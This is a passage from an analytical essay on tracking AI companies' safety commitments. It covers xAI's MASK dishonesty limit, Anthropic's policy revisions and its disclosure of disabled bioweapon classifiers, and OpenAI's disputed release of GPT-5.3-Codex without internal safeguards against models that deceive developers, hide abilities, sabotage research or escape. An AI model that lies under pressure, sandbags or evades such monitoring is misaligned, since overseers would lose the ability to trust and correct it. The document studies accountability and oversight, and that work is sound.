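xAI had one of the few commitments in any framework that an outsider could check against a single number. In August 2025 it set a limit based on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt puts it under pressure to lie. To deploy a system, xAI required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". This was a lenient standard, since a model that lied in 49 percent of the tests would pass.

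According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 one week later with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. xAI then released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but also places it just below the limit, so it is almost certainly the dishonesty rate.

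There is a case for xAI's reading, because MASK measures lying in conversation and a company could reasonably want a different test for a tool that mostly writes code. But when xAI revised its framework on 30 December 2025, four months after the release, the sentence containing the limit still had no exemption for coding models. Comparing the August and December texts would show only that xAI kept the limit, so a ledger must also track releases to show that xAI had by then shipped a model well above it.

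On 30 June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which it applies with a margin of security to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Zhu found no published explanation for the change. The new term suggests that xAI may have been adapting its text to the European code of practice, but xAI could also have kept the number under the code.

The numerical limit lasted a little over ten months. Because it was so lenient, removing it may have reduced direct protection only slightly. The greater loss is to outside scrutiny. In August 2025, outsiders could compare a published score with a published limit and ask xAI to explain the difference. Under the June 2026 wording, they cannot tell from the framework whether the same score would be acceptable.

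### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument for giving up the general pause is that the risk to society depends on what every leading developer does. It argues that if one stops while the rest carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

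Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, relies more on what he saw of the old policy in use. Making models resist jailbreaks took work from many parts of the company, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much without a requirement that everyone recognised. ASL-3 was demanding but achievable. The next levels seemed to require protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that without pausing, potentially for years, so the target no longer gave staff a clear plan to work on.

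He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not reached a threshold, in words Gallagher quotes, but he doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. He expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince the world that they are dangerous. A company that paused alone during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm.

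One episode shows how hard it is to choose between the two sides. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

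This fits Karnofsky's account of a rule that put pressure on the people applying it, but it fits equally well with the suspicion that a company will change a threshold when it gets close to reaching it. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had determined that the policy didn't require one. That makes simple avoidance a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't explain why the threshold had to be removed.

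GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and came to accept it with reservations. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could openly drop the promise and add other measures, the option they prefer. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they point out that the exception made the old commitments conditional in principle.

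They have substantial reservations. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting high risk would cause less alarm than a pause. Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. Protection against state-level theft of the weights is now only an industry-wide recommendation. They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that its efforts to win stronger regulation fall short of what its own argument requires.

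The critics accept much of Anthropic's description of the problem. Gallagher writes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher concludes that outsiders should write the standards and check compliance. Zvi's main criticism is that the new policy sets no conditions a model must meet before release and doesn't require Anthropic to keep the practical ability to stop. He worries that a company that has made no preparations to pause may not even consider it.

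Much of the disagreement is about what the old promise achieved. If Anthropic would never have paused, it mainly lost trust by dropping the promise. Yet Karnofsky's own account of ASL-3 is good evidence that a firm requirement changed the company's behaviour, even without a long pause. The defence of version 3.0 therefore depends on the new measures putting similar pressure on the company, and there is now some evidence on whether they do.

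### What each side would expect next

The two main new measures are the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. If the defenders are right, Anthropic should meet most of these goals without weakening them, and its reports should be more candid than its earlier assessments. The critics would expect Anthropic to weaken the goals as their dates approach.

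Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives former goals together with their fate, and the results up to October are mixed.

| Goal | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Inventory and costs for an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed on 5 May to 30 September; Anthropic judges that it "broadly achieved" the goal, with little work on physical security |
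| An in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October; it matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |
| Regular checks that training follows Claude's published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October; Anthropic no longer routinely runs one of the checks because it found nothing new |

The jailbreak result supports the defenders' case, since Anthropic set a measurable test in February and passed it early. The constitution goal fits that case less well. Anthropic admits that it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended, and it retired the goal after the target date had passed. It had good reason to stop a check that found nothing, but it made that decision alone. In version 3.4, it promises only to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because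 it can't reach them.

The reports have become stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers. In a July revision, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction but narrowed the group guaranteed to see the unredacted text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on policy changes since the previous report and on the coverage of unreleased models. When GovAI reviewed version 3.0, no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

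Gallagher and GovAI both thought that other companies might lower their commitments in response. Zhu counted four other developers that revised their frameworks after 24 February 2026. xAI and Naver made more weakening changes than strengthening ones, while Google DeepMind and Meta did the reverse, so there was no general weakening. Meta did change its promise not to release six weeks after Anthropic changed its own, as the critics would expect, but Meta may have been planning this for months. Exceptions for rivals had also spread earlier, which suggests that companies were moving this way without Anthropic's example.

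A further test is whether Anthropic holds back when no rule requires it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. The defenders can cite this as an example of Anthropic using its freedom to pause, while the critics can reply that it may end such a pause whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress but still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also describes a newer unilateral commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic made that commitment outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a ledger that tracked only the policy would omit it.

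The next dated test is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which Anthropic plans to produce by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the framework names a condition that outsiders can observe and commits Anthropic to slowing down when it occurs, whatever its competitors do, the critics who expect steady softening will look too pessimistic. If it depends on Anthropic's own view of its lead, it will add little to the appendix of version 3.0. Whoever keeps the ledger should save the first published text on the day it appears, as the baseline for comparing later versions.

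## Recording missed deadlines and undelivered promises

Companies publish drafts, deliver part of what they promised, move the deadline, or never set one, so checking whether they delivered on time is harder than it looks. Whoever keeps the ledger has to decide beforehand how to record each of these cases, because that decision can determine which companies count as late and by how much.

### What an entry needs

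- The promise in the company's exact words.
- The due date, and how the keeper worked it out.
- What would count as delivery, written down before the due date.
- The delivery date, with an archived copy as evidence.
- The number of days late or, if nothing has arrived, the date on which the keeper last looked.
- Any later change to the date or the promise, including a withdrawal, and whether the company made it before or after the deadline passed.

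Deciding what counts as delivery is usually the hardest part. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. If record keepers set the standard for delivery only after seeing the promised document, they may adjust the standard to fit it.

The ledger should include deadlines that companies met as well as those they missed. If it lists only missed deadlines, companies that set many dates will look less reliable than companies that set none.

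Some promises depend on an event. Magic, which develops coding models, committed to creating detailed tests for dangerous capabilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models", in a passage METR quotes. That promise can't be overdue until Magic deploys such a model. Other promises have neither a date nor an event. In its August 2025 framework, for example, xAI (2025) wrote that it planned "to add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks". The fairest treatment is to record when the company made the promise, check whether it has been met at every revision and at least once a year, and call it undelivered rather than late if it hasn't. If a later version omits the promise, it should be recorded as withdrawn.

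### The Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The Midas Project took the due date to be 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. According to the text in AGORA, each company also agreed that its framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. Outsiders can therefore check both whether a company published a framework and whether the framework contained what the company had promised.

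The Midas Project applied a stricter test and found that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. The ten included Mistral AI, xAI and Meta, although Meta had published a framework a week before the deadline. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the developers that have published a framework, and by that measure ten of the sixteen have delivered. Of the other six, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI have published none. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for on-device AI, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. A ledger could record both as partial deliveries and note what is missing.

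Of the four companies that joined later, Magic and NVIDIA have published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax have not. The British government's page shows that it added signatories to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. It would be harsh to call companies that joined so late overdue, so the keeper should leave their due date blank unless they agreed to a different deadline.

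Little has changed since the deadline. METR's *Common Elements* (2025), published that March, already listed the same twelve developers, with xAI's framework marked as a draft. The collection Zhu described in September 2026 also covers twelve. The deadline may well have prompted some companies to publish, but the only new delivery from the original sixteen after it passed was xAI's finished version, and the other six entries were still open nineteen months after the deadline.

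Some of those six might argue that they have no obligations, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That would be reasonable for a company that builds only small models, though it would then be unclear why the company signed. If a company has made this argument publicly, its entry should quote the argument.

A company may also publish a framework without carrying it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rates Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as substantially implemented, OpenAI's as in progress, and Google DeepMind's and Meta's as unclear. The ratings for Anthropic and xAI rest on the companies' own survey answers, so a company can get a lower rating by answering more modestly. In July 2026 the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the leading companies'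 frameworks had become fuller but still had "weak teeth", in part because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. Lacking numerical thresholds doesn't by itself break the Seoul promise, which allows other kinds of threshold as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.

### One xAI framework and three due dates

xAI published something on the day of the deadline. In its draft of 10 February, xAI (2025) listed eleven limits on test results, all of them placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and said it would set the thresholds for malicious use in a future version. The company expected the framework to apply only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every model it had already released or was then building. Judged by what the signatories had agreed in Seoul, this was partial delivery at best.

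In the same draft, xAI set itself a new deadline, saying it planned to release an updated version "within three months". Ten days later, xAI (2025) reissued the draft with the same sentence, so the three months could be counted from either date. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was still urging xAI to strengthen its "current draft safety framework". The finished version is dated 20 August 2025.

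| Promise | Due date | Days late on 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul: a framework by the summit | 10 February 2025 | 191 |
| First draft: an update within three months | 10 May 2025 | 102 |
| Reissued draft: the same promise | 20 May 2025 | 92 |

Gallagher describes xAI's framework as six months past a "self-imposed deadline". That figure fits the Seoul deadline, but the framework was a little over three months past the deadline xAI set in its own draft. Recording only "six months late" would omit that xAI missed two deadlines.

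The finished framework replaced the eleven placeholders with two numerical limits. One was the limit on dishonesty, and the other required xAI's models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the document would reduce risk very little. The ledger should list the framework as delivered, with any judgement of its quality in a separate column.

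### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Developers usually publish a model card, or system card, when they release a model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published one on 9 April. They also reported that OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's release.

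In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it is hard to argue that the promise didn't apply. The promise has no explicit due date, but the reports were meant to cover tests of whether a model was fit to deploy, so the release date is a sensible deadline. The entry should mark that date as the record keeper's inference.

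xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so the relevant promise is the one it made in Seoul to report its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The entry should therefore record a missing publication, without implying that xAI did no tests. xAI published its first model card in August, at about the same time as the finished framework.

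Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has set a firmer deadline for such reports, requiring developers it fully covers to publish them by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. It can still be unclear whether a release counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google first said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's existing evaluations, then later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along, which would make the card seven days late. If Google's account is accurate, the card was on time,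 but it is still unclear whether such a large gain required a published evaluation.

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* points out that the system card OpenAI published with the release of GPT-5.4 Pro covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking, a different version. OpenAI may have tested the Pro version privately.

xAI, by then part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 in 2026 with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks, as reported in Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*. It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, again without a model card, according to Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026). Before recording either as a possible breach of SB 53, the keeper should check whether the law covers the model and whether xAI published the required information under another name.

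These cases are not typical of the leading American companies. In September, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) wrote in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that most new frontier models come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations and technical reports, but that differences between them make comparison difficult.

Published results are much rarer in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for 22 of those they did so after launch. But few of these gaps are broken promises, because only two of the nine companies, Zhipu (now Z.AI) and MiniMax, appear on METR's list of Seoul signatories,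 and the review includes models released years before the summit.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, shows how to score promises that have no dates. It assesses all sixteen signatories. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

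The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest area was protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some of the companies with a zero for protecting weights also build few models of their own. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report on what they have done, for example six months after signing. Each undated promise would then have at least one date that outsiders could check.

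The study also shows why an entry needs the exact text that each company signed. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than anything then on the market, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore have to report on a new model under the September version but not the July one.

### Anthropic's dated goals

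Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains more dates than most companies' promises do. Its dated items are goals, not hard commitments, so missing a date does not breach the policy.

By October 2026 Anthropic had closed five of the goals it set in February. It counts four as complete and retired the fifth, on training Claude in line with its constitution. It finished the jailbreak-finding system 87 days early and the data-retention report three days early. The other two completed goals are harder to date. One was to choose and begin long-term security projects by 1 April. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that this was done "by April 2nd", so it was at most a day late.

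The remaining goal was to share "ambitious policy proposals" for managing AI risks by 1 July. On 8 July Anthropic said that its Advanced AI Framework met this goal. The framework is dated June (Anthropic, 2026), so it was probably on time. But Anthropic had never defined what would count as ambitious enough, and it was the one that judged whether the framework qualified.

Anthropic changed the constitution goal before retiring it. In February it had promised to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". On 10 July it changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the updated constitution. Anthropic logged this as a clarification, but the 90 days now usually start later, and never start if the company doesn't deploy the model. When Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after its target date, it said it still planned to keep the 90-day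 promise. The ledger should close the goal as not fully met and open a new entry for that promise.

Errors in dates can also create false entries. In the May version of Anthropic's (2026) Roadmap, the heading of one security goal gives a deadline of 15 September, but the update log on the same page gives 30 September. Anthropic corrected the heading on 29 July and called the 15 September date a typo. Anyone who copied only the heading could have wrongly recorded a second postponement.

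The next deadline is 15 December 2026, for a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The goal on the pace of AI development is due on 15 January 2027, but Anthropic (2026) allows itself to meet it by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal. Three older goals, on security, monitoring and automated investigation of attacks, are due during 2027.

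### When a delay is informative

One late document is weak evidence of a company's attitude to safety. Anthropic postponed its inventory for a secure research environment by 138 days. It announced the change ten days before the original deadline and explained that it was moving the resources to broader security improvements, which it expected to do more good. That explanation may be right, and a company that cared only about its record could have published a thin inventory on time. xAI's February draft was on time but contained little.

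Whether the company releases a model during the delay matters more. xAI launched Grok 4 while its framework was still a draft, and that draft excluded any model already in development in February. When a company releases a model before its safety report is ready, people use the model while outsiders can't yet examine the evidence. Holding the model back until the report is ready avoids this, though users wait longer.

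Repeated delays are also harder to explain by the difficulties of one project. xAI missed the Seoul deadline and its own deadline, released Grok 4 without a card, and a year later released two models in a row without cards. This is good evidence that publishing safety information on time was a low priority for xAI, but it doesn't show how much testing the company did.

An abandoned promise can be more worrying than a late one, because a company that delivers late has at least continued to treat the promise as binding. When the company doesn't comment, it is hard to tell abandonment from a long delay. The keeper can write to the company and record the question, the date and any reply, but an unanswered question is not enough to mark a promise as abandoned. For example, Nolan reports that xAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would appear, but the company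 published its first card about a month later.

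## Recording noncompliance: admissions, disputed readings and outside allegations

Checking whether a company published a document late only requires comparing dates. Deciding whether it broke its own rules is harder, because much of the evidence is inside the company and the rule may have more than one reading. A ledger can still record such cases fairly if each entry shows how strong the evidence is and quotes the company's reply.

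### Five grades of evidence

| Grade | What the ledger's keeper needs |
|---|---|
| Admitted | The developer states that it did not do what its framework required |
| Shown by its own documents | The developer's published texts establish both the requirement and the shortfall, so any reader can check them |
| Alleged with evidence | An outsider names a requirement and an act or omission, and gives grounds for thinking that they conflict |
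| Disputed | The developer, or somebody else, gives a specific reason why the charge is wrong |
| Resolved | A court, regulator or independent reviewer has decided the point, the accuser has withdrawn the charge, or the developer has admitted the fault and corrected it |

Most entries contain two claims, that something happened and that it broke the rule, and each needs its own grade. OpenAI, for instance, has published most of the relevant facts about its model GPT-5.3-Codex but denies that they amount to a breach. A single grade for that entry would make the facts look doubtful or the breach look proven.

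An allegation moves up to "shown by its own documents" when someone finds a dated text from the developer that proves it without any inside knowledge. It moves to "admitted" only if the developer concedes that it broke the commitment, since a company can confirm every fact and still believe it complied. A specific counter-argument moves an entry to "disputed". A bare statement that the company complies with its policies also belongs in the entry, but it doesn't change the grade because it gives readers nothing to check.

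An entry's grade can also go down. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* withdrew an earlier claim about Anthropic, apologised, and said they had corrected it everywhere they had made it publicly. Anyone who had copied the original claim into a ledger would need to record the withdrawal and keep the old grade visible, with the date of each.

The keeper should ask the developer for a reply before publishing an entry, quote any answer with its date, and not treat silence as an admission. Rewriting the rule afterwards does not resolve an entry, because the old wording was in force at the time of the conduct.

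### Anthropic's review of its first year

The fullest early admission came in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company said it had reviewed for the first time how well it had followed the policy, and it listed four shortfalls on its policy page.

| Subject | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
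|---|---|---|
| Testing every three months | Finished its latest tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used different tasks, which it considers better, without updating the policy | Reworded the policy to remove an ambiguity |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | Left out some basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step | Began to track such gaps |
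| A safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale | Ran tests in one area that it had not designed to establish the buffer | Noted the problem in the new policy |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was certainly trivial. The weak prompting matters more, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities can miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic had recorded that limitation in an internal report, so outsiders could hardly have found it themselves.

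Three of the four remedies changed the policy. For example, Anthropic missed a three-month limit by three days, then extended the limit to six months. It said that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. That may be true, but a ledger should link the admission to the revision. Otherwise, readers will see a three-day delay in one place and an unexplained doubling of the limit in another.

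A participant in the same LessWrong discussion raised an issue that the review did not list, quoting a promise from the original policy. Anthropic had promised to publish a fuller list of the security measures it had implemented for its ASL-3 level once a report by the research institute RAND was out. RAND published the report in late May 2024, and the participant wrote that the list had never appeared. On its October page, Anthropic describes security controls for that level and states that many were already in place, but presents them as non-binding plans. The keeper can therefore grade the entry as partly delivered from Anthropic's own texts, without relying on the participant's word.

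### Who receives a report inside the company

Anthropic had an internal complaints channel long before the public could read the channel's rules. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* announced the channel, which at the time let employees anonymously report concerns to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A reader suggested that if Anthropic would not publish the procedure, it could let an outside auditor assess it and publish a verdict.

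Anthropic published the procedure in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published at the time. The procedure is written for employees and board members, but AIWI interprets it as also open to research partners and outside testing organisations. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service.

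On 24 March 2026 Anthropic posted a revised procedure that it had adopted internally in February, so the public copy was out of date for some weeks. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, document its findings and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. Staff can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the choices include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not.

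If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public. A lack of public notices is therefore very weak evidence that nobody has reported a breach. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the resulting decisions were sound, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the review.

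The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation", approves decisions about models and proposes changes to the policy. An employee who thinks the officer has misread a rule can complain to someone else at the company, but the policy gives no one outside the company the power to settle the question.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows employees to raise concerns about violations, and SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to offer staff an anonymous internal channel. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has published a procedure as detailed as Anthropic's. They have mostly given public explanations case by case. Google answered questions from The Midas Project about one release, and xAI gave a reason for releasing a model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty. Meta explains revisions in a change log, which isn't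 designed to report breaches.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those it had previously described. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) calls a long gap in one of those safeguards the most serious disclosure in the August report.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could later find the affected traffic without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors,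 and many of those vendors could not have screened out attackers, even the less capable ones.

Anthropic then had a Claude model check every message people had sent through these platforms during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered.

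The gap belongs under "admitted", but whether it breached the policy is a separate question. In October 2024 Anthropic had described a plan to relax safeguards for some partners after vetting them carefully. The contractors' vetting fell well short of that, but the plan was explicitly non-binding. A record keeper should not list the gap as an admitted violation unless Anthropic describes it as one.

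The disclosure also changed an earlier risk rating. In February Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. In August it corrected that rating to low. A ledger that copied the February rating should keep it and add the correction beside it.

Self-reports can include only what a company finds and chooses to publish. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. In a separate case, Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that incidents in Anthropic's model evaluations went undetected for about three months, until the company began a review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic also had a Claude model with access to internal documents review part of the August report, and published the model's criticisms. One was that the company had fully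 redacted an incident that would have told readers a lot about how well its models are aligned.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi wrote that he had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. A ledger that ranked companies by how many failures they admitted would penalise Anthropic for this candour and favour companies that had never looked for failures.

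### Allegations against the same policy

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post by an outsider, argues that Anthropic broke version 3.0 of its policy in its handling of Claude Mythos, which it used internally and gave to a few customers before announcing it. For some internal deployments, that version required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the model's risks within 30 days. The post also argues that giving the model to outside customers might count as public deployment, in which case the discussion was due immediately. A commenter suggests that Anthropic may have planned a general release and then changed its mind, which would explain why it had prepared some of the paperwork for one.

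This is an allegation with evidence, and whether it is correct depends on what "public deployment" means and on what Anthropic had concluded about the model and when. In version 3.4, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Outsiders can't work out the deadline unless Anthropic publishes the date of that determination.

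A tracker should record criticism of a company's reasoning separately from noncompliance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that one part of Anthropic's February report does not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. This is a serious objection to the report's quality, but it doesn't show that Anthropic failed to follow its procedures.

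### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). High, the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

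OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this, but applied the High rating as a precaution because it could not rule out the danger. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests and had solved 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But it solved none of the challenges in a further test by the security firm Irregular, which covered multi-stage attacks.

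Nolan (2026) explains in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that a High rating triggers protections including tighter security and safeguards against misuse by customers. It also triggers safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The misalignment safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions.

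The dispute is about the internal safeguards. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but it checked activity only after it happened. In the system card, the company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which it explains why its protections are sufficient.

In a note in the same section, OpenAI justifies going ahead by saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's ambiguous wording could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model needed these safeguards. The company says it meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this explicit in a future version.

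*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the model had completed the full governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding on autonomy. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

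Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the new model was unable to complete tasks autonomously, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for that ability. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

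OpenAI's reading makes sense as a safety rule, because a model that is good at hacking but can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to sabotage research or escape. OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed the problem with the wording, and had some evidence that the model was not inclined to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behaviour.

The evidence on autonomy is less favorable to OpenAI, which admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. Its own analysis of the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. This improvement doesn't prove that the model had passed a threshold, especially since OpenAI had not set one. But OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it couldn't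 rule it out, while accepting substitute tests and expert opinion that the model lacked autonomy, which it couldn't reliably measure. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading.

OpenAI's documents show that it released the model without internal safeguards that met the High standard. Whether this broke the framework or the law remains disputed. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the dispute appears to be public. The reporting also needs careful citation, because Fortune updated Nolan's article the day it appeared and changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

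### Google's Deep Think update

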